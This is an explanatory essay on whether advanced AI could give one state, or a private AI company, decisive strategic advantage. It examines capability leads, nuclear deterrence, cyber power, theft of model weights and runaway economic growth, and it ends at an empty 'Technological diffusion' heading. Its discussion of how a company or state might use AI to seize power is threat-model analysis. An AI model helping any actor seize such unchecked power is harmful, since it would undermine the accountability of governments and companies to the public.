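# Advanced AI as an instrument of state dominance and as a source of private power

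## States, companies and what it means to control advanced AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may make whoever controls it very powerful, and researchers and officials disagree about whose power poses the greater danger. Some worry most that a great power, in this debate nearly always the United States or China, might use AI to dominate its rivals. Others worry that one of the private companies training the most capable models, or a few of its executives, will acquire powers that no government can check. Both groups start from much the same forecast of the technology, but they disagree about who will control it and what that control means.

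### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions differ in how much capability they require. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that could automate most of the tasks people perform. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it more exactly, as performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain.

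Many forecasters expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI's share of research effort rivals the human share, overall effort should grow at closer to the AI rate, enough for a century of technological progress in under ten years. Fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would speed up most, while drug development and particle physics would still have to wait for slow experiments.

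The argument about power centres on the term "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a lead, in technology and otherwise, "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, who analysed the idea for the research group Convergence Analysis, finds that advocates of an American race for AI express the same idea in other terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, of a "decisive economic and military advantage". What counts as decisive depends on the period. A technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*.

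Ordinary military superiority falls well short of this. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz counts all three wars as failures to impose the government it wanted. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use stone-age tools and have violently resisted contact. A modern navy could kill them all, but killing people is different from getting them to do what one wants. The example is weaker than it looks because no state has had much to gain there, as Mateusz partly concedes.

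Hegemony is also weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. A hegemon writes many of the rules of trade and security, and other states mostly follow them, but those states keep their own armies and can refuse.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could form a singleton by stopping all others from catching up, but it could also choose not to. A singleton might also arise by treaty, without any country ever being able to conquer the rest.

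### Four kinds of control

"Control" of an AI model can mean at least four things. The first is owning the company, which brings the profits and usually a say in who runs it. The second is holding the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which lets anyone with enough suitable chips run the model. The third is directing the training, which means deciding what the model will do on request and what it will refuse. The fourth is deciding who may use the model, for what purposes, and when to cut a user off. Below, *private control* means that a company or its leaders hold the last two powers. Ownership and possession of the weights matter mainly because they affect how easily a government could take those two powers away.

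A company that sells an AI model to an army still belongs to its shareholders. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company keeps the weights and can end the service overnight. If the army insists on a copy inside its own classified network, it would lose only the updates in a dispute. Either way, the company trains the model and so decides which orders from officers it is designed to refuse. The contract settles what the army may use the model for. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* recounts how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over this in late 2025 and early 2026, when they disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has since asked for $29.5 billion for government-owned AI data centres and supercomputers, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). The Pentagon could run models there, but the facilities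 would not by themselves give it a say in how companies train them.

Control of a Chinese AI company under the Communist Party's direction is divided differently. By Segal's account, the Party commands the sector by setting long-term strategy and steering private firms towards state goals, without having to own them. Yet some of these firms publish their models' weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched that model in October 2026, it promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It did so, and after that neither the company nor the Party could decide who used the downloaded copies. In practice, the hardware needed to run such models still limits who can use them. The weights of the earlier Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup that the software nonprofit Mozilla describes for running them needs 64 or more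 specialised chips, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports.

A company that keeps its best model to itself has all four kinds of control, and outsiders may not know what the model can do. Amadori and colleagues mention that in 2025 a model OpenAI had not disclosed took second place in the finals of a major programming contest. OpenAI chose to make this public. A government could still send police to a company's building, but it would first need to know that it had a reason to.

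### Four outcomes

Writers on AI and power often run together four outcomes that depend on different conditions.

Most discussion of an AI race is about one state dominating its rivals. To do that, a state needs a lead large enough to overcome its rivals' militaries, including their nuclear weapons.

Rulers don't need such a lead to use AI against their own people. A government years behind the best models could still automate surveillance with systems it buys or downloads. But the two outcomes can be linked. Mateusz warns that a race for dominance might leave power with a small class of officials and AI builders, eroding the democracy the race was meant to protect.

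A third possibility is that a company overpowers its own government. States hold hard power, the ability to compel through armed force, police, courts and the seizure of property. A company would have to neutralise that power, or make the government so dependent on its models that ministers dared not use it. Competition matters a good deal, because a government that quarrels with one supplier can turn to another whose models are nearly as good.

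Finally, a company might dominate the world, but it would need a decisive strategic advantage to do so. Bostrom allowed for this in 2005, when he wrote that a state, an elite group or an individual might gain a decisive technological lead. Segal suggests that companies with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or devise new weapons to seize power. The most direct way may be for a company to take control of its own government, since whoever controls a great power's leaders also controls its army. Segal also describes a nearer-term form of power over foreign countries that falls far short of world domination, in which a company cuts off a weaker state's access to the company's models or computing power during a dispute over tax or content rules.

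Evidence about one outcome can be nearly useless for judging another. For example, how far China lags behind the United States in AI bears directly on whether one state could dominate others, but it has little bearing on whether either government will use AI against its citizens.

### Why a lead matters more when progress is fast

The size of a capability lead depends on how fast the field is moving. If some measure of capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months is a factor of 2^(L/D). A three-month lead is therefore a factor of about 1.4 if the measure doubles every six months, and a factor of 8 if it doubles every month.

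| Capability doubles every | A 3-month lead is a factor of | A 6-month lead is a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

METR, a research nonprofit, has a measure that behaves roughly like this. It scores models by how long a task, measured in human working time, they can complete with a 50% success rate. If the leader's model manages eight-hour tasks and that length doubles every six months, a follower three months behind has a model that manages tasks of a little under six hours, and the two models are interchangeable for many purposes. If the length doubles every month, the follower's model manages one-hour tasks.

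Actual progress has been near the slow end. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, using METR's data, estimates that the capability of closed models, whose weights stay with the company, doubles every 5.5 months. Mozilla puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, about 4.4 months behind. At the closed models' pace, that gap makes closed models about 1.7 times as capable. If capability doubled monthly, the same gap would make them 21 times as capable. Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months, though its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi judged in July 2026 that the best Chinese open model was fewer months behind than its predecessors had been, but that each month now brings more progress.

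The arithmetic assumes that the lead stays fixed in months, but it may not. Amadori and colleagues set out the argument that once AI does the research, progress depends on the quality of the best AI available, so the leader moves faster than the follower and the gap widens by itself. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of only months could then be decisive. The opposing view is that no single project is likely to out-invent the rest of the world, that technology spreads through trade and theft, and that coalitions form against a front-runner. Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrases this view in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before arguing against it. Some copying is already happening. Zvi believes that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, a technique called distillation. A factor of 8 on a test also does not mean eight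 times the power, and much of the disagreement is about how capability converts into armies or income.

Fast progress also leaves less time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Legislatures and courts would still work at their usual pace, so a company or state could gain a large advantage between one budget and the next.

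### Who leads in late 2026

The most capable models come mainly from three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score among publicly available models, 368 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

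Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Zvi's median guess for Kimi K3 was six months, reasoning that it does better on benchmarks than in practical use. All these comparisons cover only released models. As Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If so, the gap between the best American and Chinese systems is larger than the public record suggests.

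Most of the money spent on advanced AI is private. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the 2024 level, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The total covers all capital spending, though most of it goes to AI, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* in International Business Times. Epoch AI estimates that those four companies and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It attributes a large part of the world's AI computing power to users other than the leading developers, so these sums do not represent those developers' budgets.

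Public spending is much smaller and less certain. For the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and for a system linking the commands of the armed services, about a quarter of what Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* reports that $46 billion of this would go to a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". The request classes that $46 billion as mandatory spending, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's mandatory money, $350 billion in all, assumes a separate budget bill. Leading Republican appropriators had cast doubt on that bill by July, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* by Lackey (2026), whose firm sells planning software to the military. In August none of the defence committees' published bills addressed the $350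 billion, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026).

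## The case that advanced AI gives one state military dominance

People who expect AI to let one great power dominate its rivals by force usually make the case in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Automated AI research gives the leader a large lead in capability.
2. The leader quickly turns that lead into weapons, cyber power and intelligence.
3. The result defeats nuclear deterrence, or makes it irrelevant.
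4. Rivals cannot copy the technology, steal it or strike in time.
5. A state holds the lead, rather than only a company inside it, and chooses to use it.

Of these five premises, the claim about nuclear deterrence is the most doubtful, followed by the claim that rivals cannot catch up. All five have to hold, so someone can find each of them likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, all five would be true only about 17 percent of the time. But the premises are linked, because a sudden intelligence explosion would widen the lead, speed up weapons research and leave rivals less time to respond. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how fast people expect progress to be.

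### The Gulf War and the medieval swordsmen

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, who compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the effect of such a lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, and had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times the defender's numbers against entrenched positions, yet the ground war was over in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the technological gap between the two sides at 20 to 30 years. The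 coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, none of which was exotic. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

Two years later, in June 2026, Amodei made a stronger claim in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines a data centre as a country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. If a nation with such AI faced one that had none, or one that was only three years behind, he writes, the contest could be like Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

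The two comparisons imply very different speeds. Aschenbrenner's century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a three-year lead would be worth about 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the Gulf War gap. Swordsmen and Marines are roughly five centuries apart, and opening that gap in three years would take progress at well over a hundred times the normal pace. Amodei offers this image as a possibility and gives no derivation, so Aschenbrenner's comparison is easier to test.

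The Gulf War is still an imperfect guide. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition bombed its army for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The coalition aimed to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Writing after the American conflict with Iran, Paul Scharre (2026) of the Center for a New American Security also doubts that the United States can repeat its old lead. He argues that it kept stealth and precision weapons to itself for a long time, whereas cheap drones and AI are already spreading to smaller states and armed groups.

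### How large the lead would be

If military progress ran at ten times its normal pace, a lead of about four months, like the one American companies held in 2026, would equal a little over three years of progress at the normal pace. That would help in a war, but it is much smaller than the Gulf War gap. The argument therefore holds only if the lead grows once AI does the research. Aschenbrenner expects it to, and thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from clearly superhuman ones.

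The best reason to think Aschenbrenner might be right is America's lead in computing power. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. If AI systems do the research, the side with more chips has more researchers. But Aschenbrenner did not dismiss China's chances. In 2024 he noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States has, and he estimated that a Huawei AI chip was only two to three times worse value than its Nvidia equivalent. Nobody has yet seen a lead widen in the way this premise requires, and Mozilla estimates that open-weight models have lately improved faster than closed ones.

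### From models to weapons

A new weapon needs a factory, a budget, trained crews and a plan for using it, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. If an AI system worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, people would still have to set up production and settle thousands of small decisions. Officials, armed services and suppliers have conflicting interests and private information about those decisions, and greater intelligence does not remove those conflicts. The largest military gains might go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, which Fearon thinks depends more on the quality of its government than on its AI.

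*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) attributes a similar objection to Scharre, that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and integration into practice. Scharre expects a "battlefield singularity", at which fighting moves too fast for human thought, but he expects it to take decades, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an October 2025 interview with him. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, treat bringing AI into national security organisations as a separate race from inventing it, so a country could win one and lose the other.

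Aschenbrenner answers that AI will also automate the factories. Robots building robots could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, with shorter delays than usual. This is possible, but it would happen late in his scenario. Humans would still have to build the first factories, and rivals could watch the construction.

Numbers may also matter more than the quality of each weapon. A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) looks at how AI might shift the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. In one of its models, which ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes, 300 superb autonomous fighters meet 950 cheap drones. Each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone, but the drones still win. This fits Lanchester's square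 law, a formula from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units:

- fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

A side outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as good to match its opponent. The formula assumes that every aircraft can fire at every other, which real battles rarely allow. Still, it suggests that a rival with somewhat worse AI and far more factories could avoid being overpowered, and Aschenbrenner thinks manufacturing is China's greatest strength. Fearon also guesses that better targeting will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory.

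Intelligence work faces fewer of these delays. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the United States probably collects far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. Better AI could find more in that data without anyone building new hardware.

A state can also acquire cyber power quickly, and there is already evidence of this. Amodei writes that his company's Claude Mythos Preview model disrupted cybersecurity worldwide and exposed risks to banks, infrastructure and national security. In his view, it proved that AI models are now strategically important. Mythos found weaknesses in software, but to disable an enemy's military network, an attacker must also get into a secret system, stay there undetected and have everything work the first time. As Winter-Levy says, the attacker cannot rehearse on the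 real target, and a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded network. Defenders can use AI to find and fix the same weaknesses, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more. The 2026 models are therefore good evidence that a lead in AI can become a cyber advantage without new factories, but they are weak evidence that such a lead can shut down a prepared military.

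Fearon thinks that if one side could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the other's communications, its conventional forces would gain a great deal, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides could break into each other's systems, he thinks this might make war slightly less likely, because no commander could be sure that a complicated attack would go to plan.

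### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Fearon argues that this ability has made economic and conventional strength much less useful against a nuclear state. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He compares wars between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome. Even a superb drone army would not change this as long as the other side could still destroy the attacker's cities.

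To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, a state would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, block the order to fire them, or shoot them down in flight. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons from within, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

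Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mostly on listening, and modern submarines are quiet enough that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might detect them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) outlines how a state that leads in AI might do this. Radar satellites would look for the wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface, and satellites with lasers would search the top 200 metres of the ocean in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a constellation of radar satellites in 2028.

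Winter-Levy thinks that watching even part of the ocean this way would take an enormous number of drones. Defenders can jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of submarines, and Russia and China can keep their submarines in waters close to home. Fearon relays a suggestion that worried states could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But it could never have destroyed them all at once, and a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

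**Mobile launchers.** The trucks that carry some of Russia's and China's missiles look more exposed. Crews hide them in tunnels and under bridges and netting, and move them at night or under cloud. Finding them requires recognising patterns in vast numbers of images, a task well suited to AI. China has also paraded many of its launchers through Beijing, where anyone could photograph them. An attacker only needs to narrow a launcher's location to an area small enough to cover with warheads.

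But a defender can hide its launchers cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster. In a crisis, it can also attack the satellites overhead. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that a defender can make the search as hard as it likes by adding decoys, and that the calculation might be intractable even for a superintelligent machine. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Geist also expects AI to be very good at deception, making it a "fog of war machine", a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

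All of these searches have to succeed at the same moment. Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, submarines and silos, and the chances are independent. It will destroy all 200 only 13 percent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and on average two will survive. At 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying all 200 rises to 82 percent. In reality the chances would not be independent, since a decoy that works against the sensors once may work everywhere. Fearon's strongest argument is that no state can test a disarming strike, so even with better intelligence a leader would lack the data to tell whether the true figure was 99 percent or 99.9.

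A good enough missile defence could intercept whatever missiles survived the first strike. Aschenbrenner mentions Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders stopped "99%". If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1 percent would have caused three nuclear explosions. Stopping a Russian attack on the United States would be much harder, since hundreds of warheads might arrive within half an hour at about 20 times the speed of sound, mixed with cheap decoys. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

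Pimpale regards cost as the main obstacle and expects AI to remove it by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so building missiles is always cheaper than stopping them. If AI did most of the engineering, the interceptor might cost only $100,000. That would be a hundredfold saving, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. His figures for two rocket companies suggest that automating office work would save even less. Research and administration account for between half and about 70 percent of their spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects some of that too, because much of the price of a specialised component pays for its design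 and testing.

In Fearon's view, a rival could get around even a perfect shield. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes, and Aschenbrenner's robot factories would not protect against bombs already in place.

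**Command systems.** Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on the networks that carry launch orders the most plausible route for AI, and also the hardest to assess because the networks are secret. The American system has more than 150 parts, some old or disconnected from the internet. Some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Fearon proposes isolating the systems more strictly and combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He adds that a communications outage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back.

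Some forces can also retaliate without a fresh order. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership was gone. Goldstein and Salib, who study the law and philosophy of AI, suggest in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that more states might adopt such systems if they feared AI, which would carry a high risk of accidental war. Fearon concedes that he has no countermeasure if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anyone's biggest worry.

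Most of his countermeasures take time, which is a weakness. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether the leader's AI advances faster than its rivals adapt. Everyone would see a state spending years filling the oceans with sensors or space with interceptors, but rivals might not notice an improvement in how it analyses its existing satellite images. In a very fast intelligence explosion, a country's mobile launchers might be exposed for some time before it found out. Rendall and colleagues also object to Fearon's general scepticism about superintelligence, pointing out that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is fair, but it does not make any particular disarming attack likely. A president who ordered one would still be risking the country's cities on an untested AI estimate that every weapon had been found.

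A leader might attack without expecting to destroy an enemy's entire arsenal. Many scholars think it makes little difference whether an attack destroys 90 percent of the arsenal, because the remaining weapons would still be devastating. But American policymakers have long placed some value on limiting the damage, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. How much risk a government would accept is a political judgement, and better sensors cannot settle it.

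The leader in AI could also gain power without overcoming its rivals' nuclear arsenals. Goldstein and Salib note that America's nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A state with far better AI could therefore win proxy wars and regional conflicts even if its nuclear-armed rivals remained safe at home. If the United States lost the AI race, they argue, it would lose its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. This is the most defensible version of the military argument because it does not require anyone to defeat nuclear deterrence, but it predicts only a large shift in influence, well short of world domination.

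### Copying and theft

The military advantage lasts only as long as rivals stay behind, and Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about that. In 2024 he judged security at American AI companies so weak that China could easily steal the algorithms needed for AGI, or the weights of a finished model. With a copy of an automated researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion, and might run it faster by taking fewer precautions. Some people doubted that thieves would know how to use what they stole. Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese engineers could already manage large training runs, and that someone could explain the missing recipe in an hour-long phone call. By his account, rivals will stay behind only if American companies greatly improve their security. Rendall and colleagues cite other writers who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

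A state that steals a model still needs chips to run it. By Kahl's figures, if the United States and China ran the same model on all their AI hardware, American companies could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. American companies would keep a real advantage in how much research they could do, but their models would no longer be better, and the comparison with swordsmen depends on that difference in quality.

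Rivals can also catch up without stealing weights, by training on a leading model's answers or learning from published work. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some people expect rivals to keep imitating quickly, while others think catching up will become slower and more expensive. A rival that fell too far behind might instead try to sabotage the leader's data centres or AI supply chain. Pimpale thinks this would work only if the rival acted early.

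Kahl doubts that the race will have a winner. In January 2026 he forecast "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with the United States ahead in the most advanced models and computing power, and China ahead in spreading cheaper models around the world and building AI into machines and factories. He thought President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers made this outcome more likely. He judged that the best American and Chinese models already differed only marginally on tasks such as translation, summaries and routine code.

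The small gaps that testers measured later in 2026 fit this forecast. They do not rule out a sudden American breakaway, since Kahl was extrapolating from an industry in which humans still directed most of the research. Models that differ little as chatbots may also differ more in weapons research or cyberattack, where the hardest problems matter most. But an advantage in factories would help a lot in war if the RAND model is even roughly right about numbers. Without a breakaway, Kahl's uneven balance is a better forecast than one-sided dominance.

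### Whose lead it would be

Governments do not always use the power they have. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 but did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and partly to their wish to avoid another war and being seen as the aggressor. Pimpale thinks such restraint could weaken. Missiles accurate to within a few metres could carry much smaller warheads, and he estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. A state that could plausibly threaten such a strike might get much of what it wanted without launching one.

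This case assumes that the state has the AI. Aschenbrenner writes that "the United States must win", and Amodei writes of "a nation that possesses powerful AI", but in late 2026 private companies control the leading American models. To turn a company's lead into military dominance, the government would have to find out what the company's best model could do and secure enough access to run its weapons research. It would also need the model to carry out military orders, including any that the company had trained it to refuse. Aschenbrenner holds that American AI companies have a duty to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies, but such a duty would not guarantee their cooperation in a dispute with the government.

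Amodei is more wary. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or companies, and he cites the East India Company and the large firms of America's Gilded Age, which captured the state or took on some of its functions. He has a stake in the matter, since he runs one of these AI companies and the tighter chip controls he favours would hold back its Chinese competitors. But the division of power he describes is real. A company that kept its best model to itself could have the world's best weapons designers and hackers while its government had the missiles and submarines, so neither could carry out a disarming strike without the other.

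## The case for dominance through economic growth

A country might come to dominate others without attacking them, by growing so much faster that their economies become tiny by comparison. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he calls his conclusions tentative. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output. He thinks that share would give the country a decisive strategic advantage, and that it could reach it without breaking any international norms. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

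### Why a larger economy might pull away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so if American output is eight times British output today, it will still be eight times British output in a century.

Davidson thinks AGI, together with robots that do physical work, would end this stability. A rich country can already buy more machines, but it can't quickly buy more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If chips and robots can do the work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, which pays for still more labour. Some of that labour does research, which makes all the rest more productive, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. He models this with the equation

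Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k is a constant. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of kY a year, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts with an output of 2, and the follower starts with 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
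|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% | 100% | 2% |

The follower nearly doubles its output and is never more than 50 years behind, because in year 50 it reaches the output of 2 that the leader had at the start. But, as with AI capability, a lead of the same number of years means a larger gap when growth is faster. In a more realistic example from Davidson, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's. At 3 percent annual growth, that puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If both countries later reach a stage at which output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

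The equation can't be literally true, because it makes the leader's output infinite in year 50. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth patterns between this and ordinary exponential growth. In one, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of output, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold at equal intervals, but output never becomes infinite. Davidson's argument therefore requires only that larger economies grow at a higher percentage rate than smaller ones; if they grow at a lower rate, the gap closes.

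As Davidson acknowledges, most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the reasons for expecting a slow transformation. Regulators have to approve new systems, firms have to reorganise and settle who is liable for mistakes, and robots, factories and power lines take time to build. People who expect a fast transformation reply that AGI could overcome these obstacles itself, which would make past technologies a poor guide. The evidence so far fits either view. People have adopted AI unusually quickly, but the review found no effect yet on the output of whole economies.

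### Trade and supply chains

Countries trade, so a country's growth depends on more than its own output. If the United States stayed at its current 25 percent of world output and cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade with each other and, according to Davidson's equation, outgrow it. He concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

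The United States might reach half of world output through its lead in AI. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and that a similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States from a quarter to about 70 percent. China, starting from a fifth, would reach two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain went from about 1 percent to 8 percent over four centuries, and gaining seven percentage points is much easier than gaining 45. By Davidson's figures, a bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would already produce just over half of world output, but losing almost any member would bring it below half.

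Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on firms in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the chips. A country that broke off trade would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of these machines. Davidson replies that the loss might be worth accepting. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better terms. And if output doubled every year, the country would soon make up the loss.

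This reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and cuts itself off. If its output falls by two-thirds and everyone else's by half, its share drops to 50 percent and it loses its majority. The side that depends more on foreign suppliers has more to lose, and the American AI industry relies heavily on chips and machines from abroad.

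### Technological diffusion

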